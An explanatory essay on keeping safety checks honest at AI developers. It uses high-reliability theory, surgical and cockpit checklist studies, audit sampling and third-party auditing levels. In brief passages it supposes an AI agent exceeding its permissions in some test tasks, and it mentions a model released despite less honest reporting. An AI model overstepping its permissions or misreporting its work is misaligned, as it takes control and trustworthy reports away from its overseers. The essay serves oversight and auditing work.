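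- Sensitivity to operations. Somebody always knows what is happening right now. Crews on aircraft carriers call this "having the bubble", meaning a shared picture of every aircraft on the deck and in the air.
- Commitment to resilience. Staff expect some surprises to get past their precautions, so they practise coping with them. When one does, people with useful knowledge gather from different departments, solve the problem and go back to their usual jobs.
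- Underspecification of structures, which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed "deference to expertise". Decisions move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. On a carrier, a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

Weick and colleagues argue that doing the same thing the same way every time is reliable only until something unexpected happens, because a fixed routine cannot deal with a situation its designers did not foresee. In their account, people in a high-reliability organization (HRO) look for trouble steadily but vary their response according to what they find. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, describes safety in *The Human Contribution* as a "non-event" that workers produce through constant small adjustments. Others rarely notice this work, because nothing goes wrong when it succeeds.

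In a habit, the action stays the same while attention falls, which is almost the reverse of what the theory describes. A team applying the theory to a release checklist would therefore keep the questions and timing fixed but expect the follow-up to differ each time. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), which applies the five processes to AI, adds that high-reliability organizations take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. A developer following this advice would test a monitor that had raised no alerts for three months.

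### How long a habit takes to form

A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same situation until the situation triggers the action. This requires a reliable cue, plenty of repetition, and an action easy enough that people do not put it off.

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy action and do it every day for 84 days after the same cue. Some ate fruit with lunch, and others went for a run before dinner. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the action felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. Many people's scores rose quickly and then levelled off, following this curve:

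automaticity on day *x* = *a* − *b* × e^(−*cx*)

Here *a* is the level at which the score flattens out, *b* is how far it has to rise to get there, and *c* is how fast it rises. With the median values from the study (*a* = 35, *b* = 30 and *c* = 0.042), early repetitions matter most, because the first day adds about 1.2 points and a day two months later adds only 0.1.

The median volunteer took 66 days to come within 5% of the plateau, with a range from 18 to 254 days. That median is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only the 39 people whose scores fitted the curve well, out of 82 who supplied enough data. The study lasted 84 days, so any longer time is a projection. About half the participants did not repeat the action consistently enough to form a habit, even though they had volunteered and chosen the action themselves.

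Later research has not made the timing much clearer. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits, but only four reported how long the habits took to form. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In one study of healthy eating, the median was 59 days, but only 23% of participants formed the habit. The review rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

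*What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) uses records of more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of handwashing in hospitals, rather than self-reports. The researchers looked for the point at which each person's behaviour became highly predictable, which took months for going to the gym and weeks for handwashing. The handwashing data came from radio tags and covered more than 3,000 hospital workers over nearly 100 shifts, according to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*. Hospital workers may have formed the habit sooner because they have many chances to wash their hands in a shift, although handwashing is also much easier than going to the gym.

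A developer that releases a model every three weeks uses its release checklist about 17 times a year. If staff needed 66 repetitions to form the habit, they would take almost four years, and many of them would have changed jobs by then. This estimate also assumes that repetitions three weeks apart count as much as daily ones, which is doubtful. Lally and colleagues found that missing one day did almost no harm, but they cite an exercise study in which people who missed a whole week were less likely to continue. An older rule of thumb considered an action habitual after ten repetitions if people did it at least twice a month. Fortnightly releases would meet that standard in about four months, but Lally and colleagues think a habit is likely to take much longer.

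Staff are therefore unlikely to go through a release checklist out of habit, so something has to prompt them every time. That need not be a problem, since Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, suggests that people may be able to keep up a new behaviour without forming a habit. But the prompt has to last. In a large Indian trial, birth attendants did fewer checklist steps after their coaches stopped visiting.

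By contrast, staff may do the checks before each test run several times a day, so these checks could become habits within weeks, and carelessness then becomes the greater danger.

### Answering without looking

On 31 August 1988, the crew of a Delta Air Lines jet went through their checklist before taking off from Dallas–Fort Worth. When they reached the flaps, the first officer gave the correct reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". But the flaps were not extended, and the aircraft crashed just after leaving the ground, killing 14 people, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The first officer had probably given that reply so many times that he could say it without looking.

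Looking at a control does not always reveal that it is set wrongly, either. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had sometimes looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it in the right one because they expected to, and answered that it was set correctly.

In 2005, Toft and Mascie-Taylor described a similar danger in hospitals. Before a treatment, one member of staff often reads out the details while another confirms them. People who do this constantly, with heavy workloads and little time, may believe they are concentrating when they are taking in very little. Toft and Mascie-Taylor call this "involuntary automaticity". Two people can then complete the check, miss an error, and go ahead with more confidence than if they had not checked.

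Toft and Gooderham argue in *Involuntary automaticity* that, because managers control the workload, a manager should answer for this kind of error if staff warned that their conditions made it likely and the manager did nothing. That seems fair and gives managers a reason to listen. However, the evidence for involuntary automaticity comes mainly from looking back at accidents, where it is hard to know how closely anyone was paying attention. Toft and Gooderham see similar conditions in the case of Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old who received 19 radiotherapy overdoses in Glasgow, but the official investigators avoided speculating about psychology.

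Research on exercise distinguishes the habit of starting an action from the habit of carrying it out. Someone can set off for the gym without thinking and still choose each exercise with care. Starting a safety check should likewise be automatic, but the person doing it should have to find out the answer each time.

**Example – the monitor that passes every week**

Every Monday at nine, an engineer gets a task with the question "Is the misuse monitor working?" She clicks "yes", as she has for the past 30 weeks, but she has not tested the monitor since the spring.

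Her manager rewrites the task so that she receives a new, randomly chosen test message and must enter the reference number of the alert it produces. The task still appears automatically, but she can no longer complete it without sending the message and finding the alert.

Degani and Wiener similarly recommend that pilots reply with the actual value of a setting instead of "set" or "checked", and touch the control as they do so. When two people check a drug dose, medication safety guidance advises the first not to tell the second what to expect. At an AI developer, a second reviewer could likewise judge a transcript before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

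### Attention and standard procedures in nursing units

If HRO theory is right, ordinary workplaces that behave more like HROs should have fewer errors. Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe tested this in two 2007 papers on American hospitals.

Vogus and Sutcliffe first developed the Safety Organizing Scale, a nine-item survey based on the five processes. Nurses rate how much people in their unit do things such as discuss mistakes, tell the next shift what to look out for, and pool their knowledge in a crisis. They collected answers from 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 hospitals. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following six months.

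Their second paper, *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways on Reported Medication Errors in Hospital Nursing Units*, used surveys of 1,033 nurses and 78 nurse managers in 78 units at ten hospitals. Vogus and Sutcliffe asked how much the nurses trusted their manager and how far the unit used care pathways, which are standard treatment plans for a particular condition. They then counted the medication errors each unit reported over six months. Units with more safety organising reported fewer errors, and the link was stronger in units where nurses trusted their manager and in units that used care pathways more.

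The care pathway result is especially relevant to checklists because it suggests that standard procedures and close attention work well together, possibly because nurses who do not have to work out the usual steps have more attention left for anything unusual. Vogus and Sutcliffe's data cannot show whether this happened. They also did not assign units to behave differently, so better staffing or some other advantage could explain part of the pattern.

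Reported errors are also an imperfect measure, since nurses may not report their mistakes. Weick and colleagues cite Amy Edmondson's 1996 finding that better-led units reported more errors. But in this case, nurses who trusted their manager should have been more willing to report errors, so underreporting is not a very convincing explanation for the lower counts.

No AI developer appears to have published a similar study. A large developer probably has enough teams to run one, by surveying them on the same behaviours and comparing their answers with the incidents they log over the next six months.

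### Practical ways to keep checks going

Developers can use at least five methods to keep a check going, but most help people either start the check or pay attention to it, not both.

| | Does it start the check? | Does it keep people looking? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Yes | No | Staff learn to clear the reminder |
| Rotating reader | No | Somewhat | A newcomer may not know what a fault looks like |
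| Planted fault | No | Yes | It takes time, and someone has to keep it out of the real results |
| Forcing function | Yes, because work stops until the check passes | No | People go round the block or satisfy it with poor evidence |
| Automated review | Yes | Software does not get bored, but the people supervising it do | One mistake can affect every case |

**Fixed triggers.** Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of plans in the form "when X happens, I will do Y". People who made such plans were clearly more likely to reach their goals, although most of the studies looked at individuals, not companies. An event is usually a better trigger than a time because people have to watch the clock to notice a time, which is why Lally and colleagues chose events as cues. A developer could start its checks when an engineer creates the release version, rather than on a date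 such as "the Friday before launch", which would move whenever the launch did.

Dietterich lists job rotation among the practices of high-reliability organisations. A reviewer who did not do last week's check cannot repeat its answers from memory. But a new reviewer who is equally rushed may be equally careless, and recognising a subtle problem in a transcript takes experience. It would be safer to rotate one person at a time and keep an experienced reviewer in the pair.

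**Planted faults.** People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered computer images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding the rare ones. Airports apply a similar idea by adding pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and then telling the screener about them.

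A safety team could keep reviewers attentive by adding a few transcripts with known violations to each batch and telling the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The reviewers should know about this practice, or they may see it as a trap. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted transcripts so that they aren't counted as violations by the model being tested.

A **forcing function** makes the next step impossible until a check has passed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 1915 writer on factory safety who wanted machines that workers could not operate until they had taken the necessary precaution. A release system could similarly block publication of a model unless the model's digital fingerprint matched the one in the test report. OpenAI's proposal to pause a training run automatically when nobody acknowledges a serious alert would also be a forcing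 function.

A strong block can change behaviour a great deal, but it can also cause harm. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 hospital clinicians to two groups. For one group, the computer almost completely blocked orders for the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with it. These clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the other group. But the block delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the researchers had to end the trial early. A developer that blocks releases therefore needs an emergency override, for example for urgent security fixes. The developer should record who uses it and why, or people will start using it whenever they are in a hurry.

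Forcing functions suit known preconditions. Software can compare two fingerprints, but it cannot tell whether the tests were worth running.

**Automated review.** In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks in products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Human reviewers had previously done most of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But NPR had seen internal documents in which the company considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

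In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Business Insider reported that Michel Protti, who led compliance for its products, told staff that automated controls had reduced the need for some roles. Neither report gives an error rate for the automated decisions, so it is unclear whether they have been better or worse than human ones. These reviews also mostly covered changes to apps. A new frontier model would be the kind of complex case that Meta said it would leave to people.

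In Meta's design, the team that wants to launch the product answers the questionnaire and then confirms its own work. A reviewer that relies on those answers will miss anything the team leaves out, and better AI would not fix this. An automated reviewer should get its evidence directly from test records and access logs where it can.

Putting a person in charge of the software is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, people lose track of what is happening when they are not actively in control. In their example, an Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018 after the automated system failed to recognise the cyclist and the safety driver did not step in.

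False alarms make the problem worse. Dietterich reports that South Wales Police used face recognition software at 15 public events. The software led them to 234 wanted people but also raised 2,451 false alarms. Someone who knows that nine in ten alerts are wrong will find it hard to examine the next one properly. This may partly explain why reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about its training environments. A developer could have software read every transcript and have people examine a random sample that includes cases the software passed and a few planted faults.

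### How a broken rule comes to look normal

Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals on shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster. The designers had not expected any damage, so it should have been a warning. But those shuttles returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) called this the normalisation of deviance. People at NASA analysed the problem repeatedly rather than simply ignoring it, and each safe flight made the next one easier to justify.

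The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that a safe flight did not prove the seals were safe when nobody understood why they were being damaged. *Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards, describes how he compared two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000 and its engineers at 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

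An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose it allows an agent to exceed its permissions in at most two of 1,000 tasks. One model does so in three, and the company launches it anyway because the launch date is close. Nothing bad happens, so three becomes the new limit, and the next model exceeds its permissions in four. Each increase looks small if the company compares it only with the previous limit.

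A developer should compare every result with the original limit as well as with the previous model. Any exception should have an end date, after which the company must either fix the problem or argue for the exception again. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release GPT-6.2 despite its less honest reporting, but if the company compares its next model only with GPT-6.2, it will lower its standard without deciding to.

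### Doubts about high-reliability theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, the parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may make matters worse because they add more parts that can interact.

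Scott Sagan found support for this view in his study of the American nuclear arsenal, *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also reached an airfield in Wisconsin, where faulty wiring turned it into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. Each safety measure was sensible by itself, but together they nearly put nuclear-armed aircraft in the air.

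Weick and colleagues reply that attentive people can change the conditions that worry Perrow, because they understand more of how the system works and interrupt it before one failure leads to another. This is fairly convincing for a model release, since a company can nearly always wait another week. It is much weaker once the model is running, when hundreds of agents can act on each other's output faster than anyone can read it. Perrow's argument is therefore a reason to run strict checks before an agent gets access, while people still have time to think.

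The original HRO researchers studied only organisations with good records, but the US Navy's submarine losses allow a before-and-after comparison. By its own count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After losing USS *Thresher* in 1963, it created SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on the parts that keep water out of the hull. It has lost only one submarine since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968. According to *Reflections on safety*, *Scorpion* lacked SUBSAFE certification because of schedule pressure. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE may not explain the whole improvement, but the record suggests that an organisation can become much more reliable on purpose.

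But SUBSAFE involves detailed inspection and certification, so its success does not show that the five processes would work by themselves. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, which is based on about ten hours of reading, notes that *Managing the Unexpected*, the best-known book on the theory, recommends many changes but does not report trying them out. The essay also describes a hospital programme after which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. It is rightly suspicious of this result. The hospital counted an event only if staff had departed from the usual standard of care, so a change in how people applied that definition could have lowered the number.

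The same essay suggests that designing new aircraft might be a better comparison for AI research than flying them, because AI researchers get slower feedback than a carrier crew. That seems right for judging whether a new model is safe. But some parts of a developer's work give fast feedback, such as testing an alarm or closing off a network, and HRO practices should transfer more easily there.

Kroll and colleagues largely agree with research on high-reliability organizations (HROs), but warn companies against treating a safety culture as something they can install. A company might, for example, appoint an official critic and assume that it has dealt with overconfidence. In experiments, devil's advocates had little effect when everyone knew they were playing a part. A real critic can be equally powerless, as the engineers who warned about *Challenger* were. Kroll and colleagues base their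 argument mainly on past disasters and have not tested their recommendations at AI companies.

Permission to raise a concern does not help much unless the organisation has agreed beforehand which concerns will delay a launch. Suppose a company has decided to delay a launch if a surprise alert takes more than 30 minutes to reach the engineer on duty. If the alert takes 50 minutes, the engineer only has to report that number, which does not require unusual courage or a sympathetic boss.

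## Finding out whether recorded checks were really done

An engineer can report that an alert took 50 minutes only if someone sent the alert and timed it, but a ticked box for "alert system tested" looks the same whether or not anyone ran the test. A company can measure its recorded completion by counting ticks, but somebody has to watch people do the checks, or review recordings and logs, to measure its observed completion.

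The evidence on how far recorded checks differ from the checks actually done comes from operating rooms and cockpits. Applying it to AI developers assumes that engineers facing a launch date fill in forms much as busy nurses and pilots do, which seems likely but is not certain.

### Forty-five operations on video

One operating room at Copenhagen University Hospital has an "OR Black Box", which records video, sound and data from the equipment. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared its recordings of 45 gynaecological operations from 2021 with what staff had entered in the patients' electronic records.

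The hospital's version of the WHO checklist has 28 items in three phases, one for each pause point: sign-in, time-out and sign-out. Møller and colleagues measured three things:

- whether the team went through each phase at the right time
- what share of the items it completed
- what share of the people present had stopped other work to pay attention.

The teams carried out a sign-in and a time-out in all 45 operations and a sign-out in 36. But the video showed them completing only 47% of the items, while the records showed 89%. On average, 76% of the people in the room were paying attention. The time-out had eight items, but its median length was about 42 seconds.

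The gap varied a great deal from one item to another:

| Item | Completed on the video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 100% | 87% |
| Check of the anaesthesia machine | 2% | 69% |
| Introductions, at time-out | 7% | 96% |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges, where there was a sign-out | 42% | 100% |

These ticks were not all false. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine but almost never announced it. They counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. A nurse who ticked these items may have meant that somebody had done the work, while the researchers measured whether the team had confirmed it together. The confirmation matters because a surgeon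 cannot act on a problem that nobody mentions, but 47% is a poor estimate of how often staff did the underlying work.

The discrepancy in sign-outs is harder to excuse. Staff recorded sign-outs for 42 operations, but the video showed them in only 36, so at least six recorded sign-outs did not take place as the hospital defined them.

The study covers a single operating room, and almost all the operations were planned and took place in the daytime. Staff sometimes dealt with sign-in items before the patient arrived, and the researchers could have missed those checks. Everyone had agreed to be recorded, and people who know they are on camera may take more care. But the system had been running for nearly a year by then, so staff had probably grown used to it.

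All three measures would work for a release meeting at an AI developer. An observer could note whether the meeting took place before the launch, how many checklist items the staff confirmed with evidence, and how many attendees were answering email. A company that recorded only the first would learn very little.

### How the method changes the answer

Three other studies measured use of the surgical checklist in different ways. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), operating-room staff at ten hospitals made 854 observations of their colleagues, as discreetly as they could. For *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019), two trained observers from outside the operating rooms watched 72 time-outs and 32 sign-outs in Basel. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist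 in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) used twelve hospitals' reports on 8,622 of their own operations.

| | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, survey of hospitals | The hospital had introduced the checklist | Over 90% of the hospitals that replied |
| Colorado, discreet observation | The team went through the item | 95–99% for the right patient and procedure, 30% for introductions, 19% for expected blood loss |
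| Basel, observers from outside the team | The team confirmed the item or phase | 96–100% for nearly all time-out items, but only 22% of sign-outs |
| Switzerland, self-reported | Staff completed at least one item in a phase | 91% of phases |
| The same Swiss data | Staff completed the whole phase | 81% of phases |

The change in definition alone lowers the Swiss result by ten percentage points. Even the lower figure is uncertain. It is probably too high because two of the hospitals did not separate partial from full completion, but some others counted a checklist as partial when only a signature was missing. Nobody from outside checked the data. Fridrich and colleagues also cite a review in which compliance ranged from 12% to 100% across studies, partly because researchers defined it differently. They want everyone to use the same three categories, with "completely applied" reserved for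 checklists on which staff have marked every item.

The Colorado survey and observations measured different things, so the gap between them does not measure false reporting. Biffl and colleagues cite a closer comparison from five British hospitals, where administrative audits put checklist use at 95%, but researchers who watched 294 operations found that teams communicated all the information in only 55%. In another study they cite, records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision phase every time, but teams had skipped most of the items or done them differently from how the checklist intended, so the Copenhagen result is not unique to one room.

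However, some of the skipped items may have been unnecessary. People who work together every day do not need to introduce themselves, and expected blood loss may not matter much in a routine hernia repair. If AI staff skip an item for the same reason, the form should let them enter "not applicable" and explain why, so that they do not have to either waste time on the item or tick it without doing it.

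Basel's time-outs may have been near-perfect because its teams were better at them. They read the whole list as the protocol required in 87% of cases, whereas in Copenhagen the list appeared only on a computer screen. But the Basel teams may also have performed better because they were being watched, since somebody acknowledged the observers in 21% of cases. Sign-outs went poorly even with observers present, because by then the surgeon or a nurse had often left, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. An AI developer would have much the same problem if it scheduled a final check after half the team had moved on to the next model.

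### Skipped and altered checklists in the cockpit

In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation system on the wrong setting. The pilots had missed the setting in their preflight procedures and again when they ran two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, wanted to know why checklists sometimes fail to catch such errors. Berman, an airline pilot himself, sat behind the crews on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from procedure that he could see, however small. He counted 194 in the use of checklists, or about three per flight. They fell into six types, starting with the most common:

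1. The crew went through a do-confirm list as read-do, setting each item as they read it.
2. A pilot answered without looking at the control.
3. The crew left out an item, or did it wrongly or only in part.
4. They started the checklist at a bad moment.
5. They ran it from memory.
6. They did not start it at all.

The first two types made up nearly half the total. In both, the crew can go through every line and announce that the checklist is complete, but nobody takes the second look that would catch a mistake.

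Even with a second pilot present, crews caught and corrected only 14% of the checklist deviations, and only one of the 48 cases of the first type. Across all kinds of deviation, captains caught 28% of the flying pilot's errors when they were monitoring, and first officers caught 12%. This suggests that junior people are reluctant to correct senior ones. An AI developer that has two people confirm each check should therefore avoid pairing a new engineer with the head of the project.

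These deviations were rare compared with the number of chances to make one. At one airline, a flight involved ten checklists with 197 items, and Dismukes and Berman think the error rate was probably well below 1% per opportunity. Most deviations had no visible effect on the flight. The study had only one observer per flight, so it can't show whether another observer would have recorded the same deviations. Berman judged whether pilots were looking at a control by the direction they turned their heads, and he usually could not tell a slip from a deliberate shortcut.

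### Why records overstate what people did

One reason is that a single person often fills in the record for the whole team. In Copenhagen only the operating-room nurse could tick the items, including the surgeon's and the anaesthetist's. The gynaecologists took part in two of the 45 sign-ins. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) cites a hospital study in which each team member led the part closest to their own job. Completion of all items rose from 54% to 97% and was still that high 18 months later. At an AI developer, whoever did a test should enter the evidence for it, rather than a project manager who has asked others about it.

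People also tick boxes for checks they haven't done because they are not supposed to proceed otherwise. Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011, and several said that staff marked the checklist complete when it was not. One surgeon thought nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another said that a list counted as complete if the team had done some part of it. The researchers had invited more than 900 people, so those who agreed may have had stronger views than most, and interviews cannot show how often false entries happen. If an AI developer's release system will not proceed until someone ticks a box, staff would have the same motive to tick it without doing the check, so the system should require the test log instead.

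Staff may also fill in items afterwards, from memory or by assumption. Copenhagen's electronic records did not show when the team had completed each item, so nobody could tell whether a tick was made on the spot or an hour later. In 31 operations staff had ticked nearly every sign-in item, and in the other 14 they had left many blank, mostly ones for the anaesthesia team. Møller and colleagues do not explain the split. Perhaps some nurses ticked the whole phase at once while others left blank what they had not witnessed. If so, a manager who praised high completion would be praising the less honest nurses.

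### An audit procedure for an AI developer

An AI developer can audit its checks more easily than a hospital can, because computers log much of the work. But a log can only show that a reviewer opened a transcript, not that she read it. Berman faced a similar limit when he watched pilots, because he could see a pilot's head turn but couldn't tell what the pilot was looking at.

An auditor could proceed like this:

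1. List every release in the past year, including releases to staff only and updates that the team called minor. Compare the list with an independent source, such as server logs or computing bills, in case someone has left a release out.
2. Pick checklist entries at random from all these releases. Also pick one release and examine it from start to finish.
3. For each entry, find the run, file or message that shows the work. Confirm that it concerns the version that the company released.
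4. Put the times in order. The test should end before the named person opens the results, and that person should open them before signing. The launch comes last.
5. Rerun a few of the tests.
6. Interview the people who signed, without their managers in the room.
7. Look for checks that have never failed.

Before starting, the auditor should choose categories for the results. "Supported", "done differently", "not done" and "cannot tell" would probably be enough. "Done differently" covers a test on last month's version or a review finished the day after launch. These checks need a separate category because grouping them with invented entries would exaggerate dishonesty, and treating them as good entries would hide a real risk.

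Unusual sign-off times are a reason to look further, but they don't prove that checks were skipped. Someone who signed 30 lines within a minute may have invented the results, or may have done the checks during the week and filled in the form on Friday. Examining the evidence behind each line should settle which happened, but only if the logs are stored where the release team can't edit them.

A rerun will rarely match the original exactly, because an AI agent may behave differently each time. If the report recorded two violations in 1,000 tasks and the rerun produces four, the difference could easily be chance. If the rerun produces ten, the auditor should ask questions, because when two runs have the same true rate and 12 violations between them, the second has ten or more only about 2% of the time. The auditor also needs the same model, instructions and tools, so can repeat the tests only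 if the developer has kept old versions.

People tend to say yes when an auditor asks, "Did you do this check?" It is better to ask them to open the evidence, show how they decided that the check passed, and say what result would have made them fail it. They may have a good explanation for a gap in the log, such as having read the transcripts on a colleague's screen. The company should promise not to punish people who admit to shortcuts, or the auditor will hear about very few.

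If every release passes a check, the check may be working, or it may be unable to detect problems. Suppose the last 40 releases all passed a red-teaming check. If each release had a one-in-ten chance of a serious problem, a working check would pass all 40 only about 1.5% of the time. The auditor can then test the check by planting a known fault and seeing whether the check catches it.

### Working out the numbers

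Suppose a release has 20 checks and staff do each one 95% of the time. If omissions are independent, the chance that staff do all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A manager who sees "95% complete" could easily miss that nearly two in three releases go out with at least one check undone. To do all 20 checks in 95% of releases, staff would have to do each one about 99.7% of the time.

In practice, omissions probably cluster. About half of the flights in Berman's study had two checklist deviations or fewer, while the others had between three and 13. If an AI developer's omissions all fell in a few rushed releases, more than 36% of its releases would have every check done, but the rushed ones would be missing many. So an auditor should report both the share of checks done and the share of releases with every check done.

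False entries need a similar calculation. If a share *p* of the entries is false and the auditor examines *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 20 random entries include one | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

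Checking 20 entries is enough to detect frequent false entries, since the sample will include at least one 88% of the time if one entry in ten is false. But even if all 20 turn out to be true, up to about 14% of the remaining entries could plausibly be false, so the sample can't show that the records as a whole are accurate.

The table also assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry. If she misses half of them, a false rate of 10% is as hard to detect as a rate of 5%, and her chance of catching at least one false entry when she checks 20 falls to 64%.

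**Example – one year's audit**

A developer has recorded every check as done. An auditor examines 20 entries and finds evidence for 15. Of the other five, three are for tests that used an older version of the model, one has no corresponding test run, and one relied on a log that the company has since deleted.

The records show that 100% of the checks were completed, but the auditor could confirm only 75% of the entries she sampled. Because the sample is so small, the share she could confirm across the whole year might be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. She cannot tell whether the result is better or worse than last year's, but she found that the release system accepts tests of the wrong version, a flaw an engineer can fix.

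### Internal auditors and embedded evaluators

A developer's internal auditors are the cheapest choice and can work all year. They need to read the release records, run logs and access logs, and their team needs someone who understands the tests. Because the company pays their salaries, they should report to a committee of the board and not to the executive who wants the launch. Similarly, several of the Canadian interviewees wanted random audits by people independent of the operating-room team or from outside the hospital.

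Colleagues can also do some of the checking. The Swiss hospitals had joined a programme in which staff watched at least 30 uses of the checklist at their own hospital and gave feedback straight afterwards. Similarly, an engineer from another team could sit in on a release meeting.

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but spend weeks or months inside the developer, as people from METR, Apollo Research and two other groups have agreed to do at OpenAI. They can watch a check as it happens, while most auditors have to reconstruct it later. To do this, they need to see the logs, attend release meetings and talk to staff without a minder. Over several months they may become friendly with the people they are assessing. Readers of their findings also need to know whether the developer pays them or they depend on grants and donations.

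The terms of access can limit what investigators report. If an engineer at OpenAI admits to ticking a box without doing the test, Apollo's agreement bars it from telling the public unless OpenAI confirms the admission or there is separate evidence, such as a log.

### Third-party auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditors see and how much they must take on trust. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

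| Level | Access | Chance of finding a false entry | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Use of several versions of a model for weeks or a few months, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Low, because auditors mostly accept what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Deeper access for several months, with samples of test logs, release checklists, decision records and interviews across departments | Good, for the entries they sample | $1 million or more |
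| AAL-3 | Any system, process or decision, over several years | High, even if staff try to hide it | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access for several separate teams, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Very high, even against determined deception | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors would do most of the procedure described earlier. They would repeat some of the company's tests, read its release checklists, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. One of the paper's sample conclusions for this level is that the company followed its release gate for a particular deployment.

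Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That is realistic, since they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach in January 2026. But an AAL-1 audit cannot detect a gap between a company's documents and what its staff do, which is the problem that the Copenhagen video revealed.

The paper recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a developer could refuse access whenever it had skipped a check, and auditors could report only that they cannot tell whether the check was done. The paper also recommends that each finding lapse when the facts behind it change, because a developer can give a model a new tool or loosen a filter within days, and an audit of the old version may then mislead people.

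The paper requires someone other than the developer to pay for an audit at AAL-3. At lower levels the developer can pay, subject to safeguards such as cooling-off periods for people who move between developer and auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Even $1 million is little to a company that spends billions on computing. It would be better if developers didn't pay their auditors directly at AAL-2 either, perhaps by using a fund to which all developers contribute. The authors also want other ways of paying auditors explored urgently. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more audits being done.

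### Illinois's audit law

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of this kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It applies to large frontier developers, with a revenue threshold of $500 million, and sets penalties of up to $3 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and have an annual audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so there are no results to judge it by yet.

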